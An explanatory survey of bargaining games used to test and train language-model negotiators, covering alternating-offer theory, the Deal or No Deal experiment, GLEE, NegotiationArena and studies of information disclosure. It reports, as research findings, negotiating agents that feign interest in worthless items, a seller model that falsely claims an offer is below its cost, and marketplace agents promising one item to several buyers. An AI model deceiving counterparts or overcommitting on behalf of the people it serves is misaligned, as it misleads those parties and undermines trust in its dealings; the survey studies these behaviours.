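# Bargaining games as tests for language-model agents: dividing a resource, designing the game, and using a language model as the other side

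## What a bargaining game is and why language models are tested with it

A bargaining game is a small negotiation with written rules. Two players exchange offers to divide something or settle a price, and the deal they reach determines what each of them gets. Economists have studied such games since the mid-twentieth century. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash described two individuals who "have the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than ...". Both gain by agreeing, but they may want different agreements. Researchers now give these games to large language models to test how well they negotiate or to train them to negotiate better.

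### A split of $100

Suppose Ana and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Economists call this alternating offers. After four rejected offers, the game ends and each player receives a disagreement payoff, which is $10 for Ana and $30 for Ben. Each player knows only their own disagreement payoff.

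Ana first asks for $70, which leaves Ben $30. Ben would get $30 without a deal, so he refuses and proposes $60 for himself and $40 for Ana. The $40 is four times Ana's disagreement payoff, but she has another turn, so she rejects the offer. She then asks for $55, leaving $45 for Ben. He accepts, and the game ends after three offers.

A player's reservation value is the worst terms they can accept without doing worse than having no deal. Ana's is $10 and Ben's is $30. The surplus is what a deal adds over no deal, here 100 − 10 − 30 = $60. Ana finished $45 above her reservation value and Ben $15 above his, so Ana took three quarters of the surplus even though the split looks nearly even. Ana can't see this, because Ben's reservation value is private information. If she had known it, she could have held out for almost $70. Much of the skill in the game is guessing the other side's reservation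 value from their offers and remarks while revealing little about one's own.

Many researchers simplify the game by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does. Many also reduce the money after each round without a deal, following a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

Any split that hands out the whole $100 is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can improve it for one player without making it worse for the other. A deal that left $20 undivided would not be efficient. Money on its own is a distributive issue because one side's gain is the other's loss. Issues are integrative when the sides' priorities differ, so that a trade can help both. Say Ana and Ben must also divide two concert tickets, each worth $50 to Ana and $5 to Ben. If they halve everything, Ana ends up with $100 of value and Ben with $55.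 If Ben then sells Ana his ticket for $20, she has $130 and he has $70. Both are better off, so the even split was not Pareto-efficient. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game with three issues that the players value differently, to test integrative bargaining.

Selling a house is the same problem, except that the two sides agree on a price instead of dividing a sum of money. If the seller can't go below $225,000 and the buyer can't go above $235,000, any price in between suits both, and the surplus is $10,000. Papers use different names for the two versions. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, a benchmark of language-based economic games, use "bargaining" for dividing money and "negotiation" for agreeing on a price, but note that economists often use the words interchangeably. *Large language models converge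 on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* classifies dividing money as "negotiation". Below, "bargaining game" covers both versions, and "price negotiation" means the version with a buyer and a seller.

### What evaluators get from the games

Open conversation is hard to grade because any message has many reasonable replies, and somebody has to judge them. In a bargaining game, the players can talk freely, and a program can still compute the result from the final split and the players' values. This makes large experiments practical. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tested every ordered pairing of four models thirty times in each combination of three games and four languages, for a total of 4,320 runs. For each run, the software logged the dialogue, the offers it extracted from the text and the final payoffs. The *GLEE* dataset contains more than 80,000 games among 13 models.

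The games also test abilities that a single question and answer can't show, because an offer made now changes what the other side will believe and accept two turns later. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) lists what the money-splitting game tests: backward induction (reasoning from the last round back to the present one), anticipating the opponent's reservation value, and using offers as signals to probe the opponent's patience. Wording may also change how the other side reacts to the same numbers. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a partner who proposes a 40–60 split and can justify it by the other side's expertise or by resources already invested.

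The program can calculate a payoff exactly, but the payoff depends on both players. Winning $55 from a hard bargainer takes more skill than winning it from one who concedes easily. In *GLEE*, no model came out best on any measure, and a model's performance depended strongly on which model it played against. It therefore helps to distinguish the evaluated agent, the language model whose ability the researchers want to measure or improve, from the counterpart, the person or program on the other side. A simulated counterpart is a prompted language model playing that role, often one stronger than the evaluated agent.

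Most studies use the games for measurement. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) put small OpenAI models and people into a price negotiation with the $225,000–$235,000 range described above. When the players could exchange only numbers, every language-model buyer opened at $225,000, while people opened nearer the middle and reliably settled around $230,000. The paper interprets the models' fixed opening as a failure to infer value, although a low first bid is also a common buyer's tactic.

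The same payoff can also be used for training, since a learning algorithm can reinforce whatever behaviour led to a good deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) applies this to buyers and sellers with hidden reservation prices, in a simulator that follows the offer-and-counteroffer procedure of eBay's Best Offer platform.

Other researchers put many agents into one market and study the combined results of their trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The employees rated the two models' deals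 as almost equally fair. Some failures appear only at the scale of a market, because each negotiation can look reasonable by itself. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated marketplaces of 100 agents each and found that, under ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise one item to several buyers.

### Books, hats and balls

Much of this work goes back to an experiment by researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, adapted a task that David DeVault and colleagues had built for teaching people to negotiate. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player gets a private, randomly generated value for every type of item, under three constraints:

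- the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player;
- every item is worth something to at least one player;
- some items are worth something to both.

The constraints prevent both players from scoring 10 but still leave room for trades. In one game from the paper, the pool held a book, a hat and three balls. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the person took the balls for 6.

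The players write to each other in free text, with no required format for offers. When one of them marks the conversation as finished, each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the two entries conflict, both score zero, so a player who bargains hard but misreads the conversation earns nothing. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero.

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues between people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for the maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns. People reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-efficient.

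The researchers then trained a neural network, tiny by later standards, to imitate the dialogues by predicting each next word. It wrote fluent English and gave in too easily. They tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays complete games and adjusts itself according to its score. The counterpart in these games was a frozen copy of the imitation model, an early simulated counterpart. After each game the algorithm credited every word the agent had produced with

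γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score in that game, μ its running average score, T the length of the dialogue, t the position of the word, and γ = 0.95. Words from better-than-average games became more likely, and words near the end of a dialogue counted most. (γ belongs to the learning rule; delay cost the players nothing.)

The other remedy, which Lewis and colleagues call rollouts, works while the agent is playing. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the one with the best average result. The researchers tested every version on held-out scenarios, against the imitation model and against people who believed they were talking to other people. The scores below are averages out of 10. The agent's score comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

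| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deal rate | Score against people | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% |

The gains are large against the imitation model but mostly disappear against people. There, the agent with both remedies scored 4.6, slightly less than the 4.7 of plain imitation, and reinforcement learning alone lowered the agent's score. Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal*, described the best agent as matching human negotiators. It did outscore the people it played, 4.6 to 4.2, but mainly because they did badly too, since people averaged 5.8 against plain imitation. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0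 points to the person's 7.1, but it closed too few deals.

Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures to the agents' stubbornness. The trained agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on the imitation model. People often chose to end with zero rather than give in, and training had not prepared the agents for that. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found the same mismatch when they trained new agents on the game.

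The paper also reports that the agents had "learnt to deceive". In one game, only the two hats had any value to one of the agents. It began by asking for everything except the ball, then "conceded" four worthless books and finished with all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases and stress that nobody had programmed the tactic. The example doesn't fully support the word "deceive", since an agent that had only learned to open with a large demand would have produced the same conversation.

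The experiment became famous because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both agents learned at once, which is why Lewis and colleagues had frozen the counterpart. This could happen because the score depends only on the final split, so two agents that learn together can settle on any code that gets them a good split, even if it is ungrammatical. Press reports printed samples such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me", and the story grew into claims that Facebook had shut down its bots in alarm. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced the story from one outlet to the next as it grew. Facebook had not done so, according to Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the set-up and carried on.

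Besides freezing the counterpart, Lewis and colleagues inserted one round of ordinary imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. This limited the drift, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words people wrote, still rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test dialogues. They point out that some of the rise may reflect different choices about what to ask for rather than worse English. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2018) later separated the choice of what to say from its wording. They let the reward change only the choice and held fixed the part of the network that produced the wording.

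## Choosing what is divided, what each side wants and what each side knows

The designer of a bargaining game has to decide early what the players will divide, because this choice determines which skills can affect the score. Most games for language models use one of four designs.

A pot of money is the simplest thing to divide. There are no trades to discover, so the result depends on how hard each player bargains and whether they reach a deal at all.

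When two sides bargain over a price and each has a private limit, each side also has to guess the other's limit. In some games, they have to notice that no price suits both.

A pool of items with private values makes trades possible, as with Ana and Ben's concert tickets.

A contract with several terms, such as the rent and the length of a lease, allows trades too. It can also include a term on which both sides want the same thing, which a pool of items can't do because each item goes to only one player. But the players have more to read and more ways to misread it.

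The choice of game can affect what a study finds. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the same change in seven games by letting one of the two agents consult a simulated user during the negotiation, instead of working from a written description of what the user wanted. Across eight models, agents with a user earned 35.8% more in a simple price negotiation and 25.9% more when splitting $100. In two item pools (books, hats and balls, and a camping game with food, water and firewood), the average change was 1% or less, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues suggest that hard bargaining is not enough in a pool, where players also gain by finding trades. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gains were only 1.4% and 12.4% in their other two price negotiations, over a used car and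 a bicycle.

### One pool of items, worked through

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide one book, two hats and three balls. Ana values the book at 4, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. Ben values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. The whole pool is worth 10 to each of them, as in the game by Lewis and colleagues, and both get 0 if they don't reach a deal.

There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways to divide the pool. The hats are worthless to Ana, so an efficient deal gives both to Ben. Both players want the book and the balls, but not equally. The book brings Ana 4 points and costs Ben 1, while each ball brings her 2 and costs him 1. Ben should therefore give up the book before he gives up any ball. That leaves five Pareto-efficient deals:

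| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's score | Ben's score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, 3 balls | 2 hats | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| book, 2 balls | 2 hats, 1 ball | 8 | 7 | 15 | 56 |
| book, 1 ball | 2 hats, 2 balls | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| book | 2 hats, 3 balls | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose instead that they take three items each. Ana gets the book, a hat and a ball, and scores 6. Ben gets a hat and two balls, and scores 5. Ana's hat is worth nothing to her, and if she gave it to Ben, he would score 8 and she would still score 6. The first two deals in the table are also better for both players than this split. An agent that divides items by count will keep making this mistake, and a game about dividing money would never expose it.

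Efficiency doesn't determine which of the five deals is best. The deal (10, 6) has both the largest sum, 16, and the largest product, 60. Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over no deal. But if the evaluator cares most about whoever does worse, (8, 7) is best, because the worse-off player gets 7 instead of 6. It makes sense to choose the measure before running anything, since an agent that moves from (10, 6) to (8, 7) raises the worse-off player's payoff but lowers the sum and the product.

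The last row is efficient but unlikely, because Ana gets nothing there, just as she would without a deal. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of realistic negotiations, notes that a player who is indifferent between a deal and no deal may reasonably walk away because of risk, effort or reputation.

The pool can stay the same while the players' objectives change. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, paid each player of the books, hats and balls game

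X + λ · Y

where X is the player's own score, Y is the other player's score, and λ is a number from −1 to 1. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary game. With λ = 1 both players receive the sum, so Ana and Ben would both want (10, 6) and would have no reason to hide their values. With λ = −1 each player receives the difference between the scores, and the reason to agree disappears. None of the 24 splits gives Ana and Ben equal scores, so every deal would leave one of them with a negative reward, and that player would do better to refuse.

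The objective also changes how much help an agent gets. With no training on the game, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with people in 32.7% of cooperative games and 13.3% of ordinary ones. Liao and colleagues observed that people who shared the reward guided the model past its mistakes, for instance by suggesting which items to propose. A good cooperative score may therefore depend heavily on the partner's help.

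The paper also reports that, over many random pools, two players in the ordinary game can't average more than 7.5 points each, even though one player can score 10 in a single game. An average of 6 is therefore 80% of the highest possible average.

### Drawing the payoffs, including some with no deal

An evaluator who reuses one set of values learns only how an agent handles that set, so most evaluators draw the values at random. Unrestricted draws produce many uninformative games, which is why Lewis and colleagues imposed their constraints on item values.

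Price negotiations have a similar problem. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are drawn independently from the same range, half of all pairs leave no profitable price. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) drew both uniformly between 20 and 100, discarded the unprofitable pairs, and kept 15 that covered small and large surpluses: five of up to 15, five between 15 and 35, and five above 35. The agents knew the range but did not know that pairs had been discarded. A seller with a cost of 90 would have calculated a one-in-eight chance that the buyer's value was higher, when it always was. In the games that gave agents no other information, some pessimism was therefore justified by the misleading information they had.

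There is also a good argument for keeping some unprofitable pairs. In the house sale from *LLM Rationalis?*, an agent that always meets in the middle settles at $230,000 and looks competent. If the two limits are swapped, so that the seller needs $235,000 and the buyer can pay only $225,000, the same habit costs each side $5,000. Only a game without an acceptable deal can show whether the agent would walk away, and *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes such games for this purpose. The deal rate is also less useful when agreement is almost automatic. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models negotiated quantities and payments between a seller and a buyer with private information about demand, and they agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations.

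Agents sometimes accept losing deals. In one price negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer with a value of 41.4 accepted a price of 55. In its private explanation, it calculated that the deal would lose 13.6 and concluded "reject instead". The model tried to accept a losing deal 13 times in 180 negotiations with limited information, and in 11 of those cases it recommended rejection in its explanation. It made no such attempts in 90 negotiations where it was given both sides' limits. The software blocked all 13 deals and gave both players zero, the same score as an ordinary failure to agree. The rule is defensible, but an evaluator who adopts it should count blocked deals separately, because they can't be identified from the payoffs.

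### Two benchmarks from 2024

Two early benchmarks show how these choices worked in practice. Their models are long out of date, but later studies still reuse the games.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a rental contract negotiated by a landlord and a tenant, who each see only their own payoff table. As the rent rises from $500 to $1,500 in eleven steps, the landlord's payoff rises from 0 to 10 and the tenant's falls from 10 to 0. Their interests also conflict over subletting, which can be set from 0 to 10 days a year. The lease runs from 6 to 36 months, and here both payoffs rise together, so the players only have to discover that they agree. Davidson and colleagues call this a compatible issue. If the players leave any issue open after ten rounds, both get zero.

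In some games the two sides also gave the issues different weights, which creates room for trades. Let the landlord's weights be aᵢ and the tenant's bᵢ, with each set adding up to 1. For issues in conflict, the largest combined payoff is

Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

which the players reach by giving each issue entirely to whoever cares about it more. Suppose the landlord puts 0.7 on rent and 0.3 on subletting, and the tenant does the reverse. Splitting both issues down the middle gives each side 0.5. If the landlord gets the best rent and the tenant gets the best subletting terms, each side has 0.7.

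The models of the time rarely found such trades. Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed the entrance test, which required at least one agreement in ten games against themselves. The other models played against themselves in two-issue conflicts where the two sides weighted the issues differently. Their completed deals gave each side an average score of 0.45 to 0.56, and a score of 0.5 requires no trade. GPT-4 completed only 5% of those games.

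When the only issue to settle was the compatible one, where both sides wanted the same outcome, GPT-4 agreed in 58% of games and its deals earned 99% of the maximum. Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games, but its deals earned only 61%, as one would expect if it compromised when it didn't need to. When different models played each other, GPT-3.5 led most categories and GPT-4 finished near the bottom of many. GPT-4's exact rank is uncertain because cost limited it to about 15 games per setting.

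*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the NegotiationArena platform, which has three games: a price negotiation, a $100 split and an exchange of resources. Each ordered pair of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played 60 negotiations. In the price negotiation, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, and most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 did best as a buyer, paying 41 on average and gaining 19 of the 20 points of surplus. In the $100 split, where one player begins with all the money, Claude 2.1 kept more than $60 on average against every opponent.

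The exchange game's stated goal was ambiguous. One player held 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other held 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each had to maximise its total resources. If every unit counts the same, a swap can raise one player's total only by lowering the other's. GPT-4 often said it wanted to "diversify" and offered 10 X for 3 Y, which is a blunder under the scoring rule but might be sensible for a player who values variety. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that so general a goal allows different strategies. Giving each player private values for each unit would have removed the ambiguity.

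They also changed the amounts while GPT-4 played both sides. The size of the pot shouldn't affect a rational split, but at $10 billion the first player's share rose to almost 79%. In another test, they raised the buyer's limit to roughly ten times the seller's cost. The buyer then answered the seller's opening price with a higher price in 41% of games, compared with 11% at normal values. A benchmark that always used limits of 40 and 60 would have missed this error.

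A famous game carries a further risk, because the model may have read about it. In the classic ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero, as game theory recommends. It had probably learned this textbook answer to the standard version, and it sometimes named the game in its reasoning. When Bianchi and colleagues added one turn before the final offer, GPT-4 became less willing to accept as the offers became less fair, even though accepting any positive amount was still the best final move.

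Both benchmarks used only a few games, and a ranking from a few games may not hold in others. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* tested this on a different benchmark, in which six parties negotiate five issues. They ran each game 20 times per model. Mistral-Small reached an acceptable deal in 80% of runs of the base game, 40% of runs of a second game and none of the runs of a third. GPT-4o mini did so in 55%, 15% and 55%. With so few runs, Mistral-Small's 25-point leads in the first two games could be luck, but its 55-point deficit in the third is very unlikely to be.

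The games were also less varied than they appeared. All five were about construction projects, and so were ten more that GPT-4 wrote from the benchmark's prompt. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, GPT-4 produced other settings, including a military budget and a conference. The payoffs were similar too, with 55 to 57 of the 720 possible deals acceptable in every game. A new story adds little variety if the payoffs stay similar, so an evaluator needs to vary both and report the results for each game separately.

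### What each side knows about the other

The designer also controls how much each player learns about the other side's values. In a small test by Davidson and colleagues, the deal rate rose from 40% to 42.5% when both GPT-3.5 players could see the payoff tables. But the two sides gave each issue the same weight in those games, so the players couldn't have found a profitable trade in the tables.

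Erdogan and colleagues ran a much larger test with ten models, mostly pairing each model with a copy of itself and telling every agent to maximise its own gain. They compared three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values. At the coarse level, agents in a trading game also knew how the other side ranked the resources, and agents in a price negotiation also knew whether a profitable price existed. With full information, agents knew both sides' exact values.

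The trading game adapts the exchange from NegotiationArena and gives each player a private value for every unit. In one market, player A holds three X and one Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Player B holds one X and three Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300, the maximum. A would do better by trading one X for three Y, which would give A a gain of 120 and B a gain of 80 but lower the total to 200. A can tell that B would profit from this second trade if A knows B's exact values, but not if A knows only that B prefers X.

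Several models used the exact values in this way. Across 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the maximum total gain with coarse information and 90.8% with full information. In markets where B had more room to make such demands, the average number of counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B ended up 11.1 percentage points better off and A 22.5 points worse off.

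Other models did better with full information. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% with the hint to 85.6% with the exact values, and both of its players gained. GPT-5.1 fell from 97.2% to 88.4%, so its lead over Sonnet 5 shrank from 25 points to less than 3. Anyone comparing models needs to state which information the agents had.

The coarse hint works well with two resources because the agents can work out from it which way each resource should go. With ten resources, swapping everything each side has in abundance captures only 43–72% of the maximum, and the agents have to choose what to leave out. In that game, nine of the ten models did better with full information than with coarse information, while GPT-6 Sol did about the same with either. Conversation can partly replace information given at the start. When the limit rose from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 improved by 30.6 points if the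 agents began knowing only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they began with full information.

In a further test on two-resource markets, a third copy of the model was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a trade that both players had to accept. With full information, the total gain was now close to the maximum. Knowing the exact values helped in finding a good deal, and the losses in direct negotiation came from agents using those values to claim a larger share.

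*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that, in negotiations over several issues, agents that knew the other side's preferences often identified its priorities early and correctly but did not reliably get better deals for themselves. The prompts may explain part of the contrast with Erdogan and colleagues' trading agents, which were instructed to calculate the other side's gain for each serious offer and then seek the best deal it would probably accept. Those instructions explained how to use knowledge of the other side's preferences, which the agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* failed to do.

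In a price negotiation the total gain is fixed, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the players shared it. For a seller's cost c, a buyer's value v and a price p, the score is

4 · (v − p) · (p − c) / (v − c)²

An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split 0.75, a 90–10 split 0.36, and no deal 0. With up to six messages, full information raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three. GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, but whichever copy of Grok moved first took most of the surplus.

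Each agent had instructions to get as much as it could, and the copy that moved first did, so the score of 0.17 does not show poor bargaining. The score is suitable for a designer who wants balanced deals, but not for measuring one agent's skill.

The effect of full information also depends on the size of the surplus. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models with each other, full information helped every pair by 8 to 78 points on a 100-point scale if the surplus was small. Few prices are acceptable to both sides in those games, and knowing the exact limits makes them easy to find. When the surplus was large, full information lowered the results of the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. These figures come from only a handful of combinations of cost and value for each size of surplus.

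A designer can choose to inform only one side, but this doesn't guarantee that side an advantage. When the seller made the only offer, knowing the buyer's limit rather than just the coarse hint raised the seller's gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller could only accept or reject it, so the seller had little use for the buyer's limit. Knowing the limit left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models.

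Hidden limits also make bluffing possible, and the evaluator can check bluffs against the true values stored in the software. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The seller had just calculated in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer believed the claim but raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused again, so both got nothing, although both would have gained from a deal at 26. Erdogan and colleagues caution that one conversation doesn't establish deceptive intent.

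The largest losses from full disclosure came in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. A pair could trade only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Nine of the ten models did worse with full information. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum gain, and Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Many pairs that could have traded profitably therefore failed to, and they had no chance to make another offer, as they would in a conversation.

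## Setting the order of offers, the deadline and the cost of delay

After choosing what the players divide, the designer decides who proposes first, how many offers the players may make, and how much each round of delay costs them. These rules alone can change a rational player's share from a fifth of the money to nearly all of it.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose Ana and Ben divide $100 again, but now both get nothing if they don't agree. Ana proposes in odd-numbered rounds and Ben in even-numbered ones. The designer makes delay costly by giving each player a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the player's payoff for each round of delay. Ana's factor is a = 0.9, so $50 in the next round is worth $45 to her now. Ben's is b = 0.8, so the same $50 is worth $40 to him. Both players know both factors, and there is no deadline.

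Rubinstein's 1982 model predicts the split, assuming both players reason perfectly and neither believes a threat the other would not carry out. Let x be the share Ana keeps when she proposes and y the share Ben keeps when he proposes.

1. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he can keep y one round later, which is worth b·y to him now. Ana has no reason to offer him more than that, so x = 1 − b·y.
2. By the same reasoning, Ben offers Ana a·x when he proposes, so y = 1 − a·x.
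3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − b·(1 − a·x). Solving for x gives

x = (1 − b) / (1 − ab)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, x is 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. Ana asks for $71.43, and Ben accepts the remaining $28.57 because the $35.71 he could keep in the next round is worth only $28.57 to him now. The cost of waiting determines the split even though they agree in the first round.

If Ben proposed first, Ana would get 64% instead of 71%, so moving first gains her about 7 percentage points. The rest of her advantage comes from her patience. The steps above assume that each player keeps the same share every time they propose, but Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if both players choose their best move at every point in the game. Game theorists call such play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, shortened to "equilibrium" below.

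A deadline changes the calculation because somebody now makes the last offer. If the game ends after two rounds, that is Ben. Ana would accept almost nothing in round two rather than leave with nothing, so Ben could keep the whole $100. This is worth $80 to him in round one, so Ana has to offer him $80 and keeps $20. For longer games, the same reasoning runs backwards from the end. If xₙ is Ana's share in a game of n rounds, then

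xₙ₊₂ = (1 − b) + ab · xₙ

| Number of rounds | Who makes the last offer | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100% |
| 2 | Ben | 20% |
| 3 | Ana | 92% |
| 11 | Ana | 77.0% |
| 12 | Ben | 61.5% |
| 13 | Ana | 75.4% |
| No deadline | Nobody | 71.4% |

Ana still loses 15 points when the game is extended from eleven rounds to twelve. A designer who picks an even number of rounds, such as ten or twelve, gives the last offer to the second player, perhaps without meaning to.

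If neither side discounts, a and b are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. Neither side loses anything by refusing, so the bargaining model doesn't predict a particular split. When the factors are very close to 1, the split depends heavily on small differences between them. Ana gets 50.3% if both are 0.99, but 67% if a = 0.99 and b = 0.98. If the designer adds a deadline but no discounting, the player who makes the last offer takes everything.

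### GLEE: one game in 384 versions

Shapira and colleagues varied these rules systematically in *GLEE*. Its bargaining games are Rubinstein's game with language models as players, in every combination of the following settings:

- a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1 for each player;
- a pot of $100, $10,000 or $1 million;
- a deadline of 12 rounds, or a much later one that the players don't know;
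- discount factors that both players know, or that each player keeps private;
- offers with a free-text message attached, or offers alone.

That makes 384 configurations. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 played 33,700 of these bargaining games. The rest of the dataset is price negotiations and a game about persuading a buyer.

The prompts describe discounting as inflation. In the paper's sample game, Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000, which keeps its value for Alice but loses 10% a round for Bob. Alice asks for $900, Bob refuses and proposes $500 each, and Alice accepts. By backward induction, Alice should have opened by asking for about $410, because Bob has the last offer, and Bob needed to offer her only $344 in the second round. Without the deadline, Rubinstein's formula would have given Alice the whole $1,000, because the money doesn't lose value for her as she waits.

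*GLEE* scores each game on two measures. If the players agree in round t and Alice gets a share p, then

efficiency = a^(t−1) · p + b^(t−1) · (1 − p)

fairness = 1 − 4 · (p − ½)²

The sample game has an efficiency of 0.95 and a fairness of 1. Any first-round deal has an efficiency of 1 regardless of the split, so efficiency mostly reflects how quickly and how often the players agree. The equilibrium split between Ana and Ben, 71–29, has a fairness of 0.82.

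If the players never agree, efficiency is 0 and fairness is 1, because both players get the same amount. Two agents that reject every offer would therefore have a perfect fairness score, so *GLEE*'s fairness averages are hard to interpret without the deal rate. Erdogan and colleagues use an algebraically equivalent formula for price negotiations, but they set fairness to 0 when there is no deal.

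Shapira and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of the rules from those of the models. The ranges below, in percentage points, cover the combinations of the other two settings. Each estimate has a margin of error of about half a point.

| Change in the rules | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 12-round deadline instead of an unknown one | −3.0 to −3.7 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| Both discount factors known instead of private | −1.2 to −2.9 | −2.8 to −3.8 |
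| Free-text messages allowed | +0.6 to +1.9 | +0.9 to +1.7 |

All the effects are small. Because a failed game scores zero, three or four extra stalemates per hundred games could account for the deadline's effect. The effect of information fits several of Erdogan and colleagues' games, in which agents used exact knowledge of the other side to claim more. Claiming more isn't necessarily a mistake, because the equilibrium split is also uneven when one player is more patient. Shapira and colleagues write that information appears to do harm only when the players can exchange messages, but their table also shows a drop without messages, and the drop in efficiency is larger without messages than with them.

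In *GLEE*'s price negotiations, which have no discounting, knowing the other side's value raised efficiency by 7 to 13 points, because players could then tell whether an acceptable price existed. Allowing ten rounds instead of one added another 9 to 11 points. The fairness scores for these games are not very informative, because the formula compares the price with the overall price scale instead of the surplus. If a seller values an item at $100 and a buyer at $120, a price of $120 gives the seller the entire surplus and still scores 0.96.

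The models' rankings depended on their role and their opponent. Of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3-mini was the worst first proposer but the third-best second player. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest second player. Mistral Large did best against it as first proposer, despite ranking eleventh in that role overall. Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not change how efficient or fair the games were.

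Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people through Mechanical Turk, of whom about 1,700 played the bargaining game. As first proposers, people earned 6.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in that role, and more than any other model. As second players, they earned 17.1 points less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and less than any other model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the first offer anchors people's expectations. When a model proposed first to a person, its opening offer correlated at 0.63 with its final payoff, compared with 0.18 when a person proposed first to a model. But the 0.63 correlation would also be high if people accepted more opening offers, because the payoff then equals the offer.

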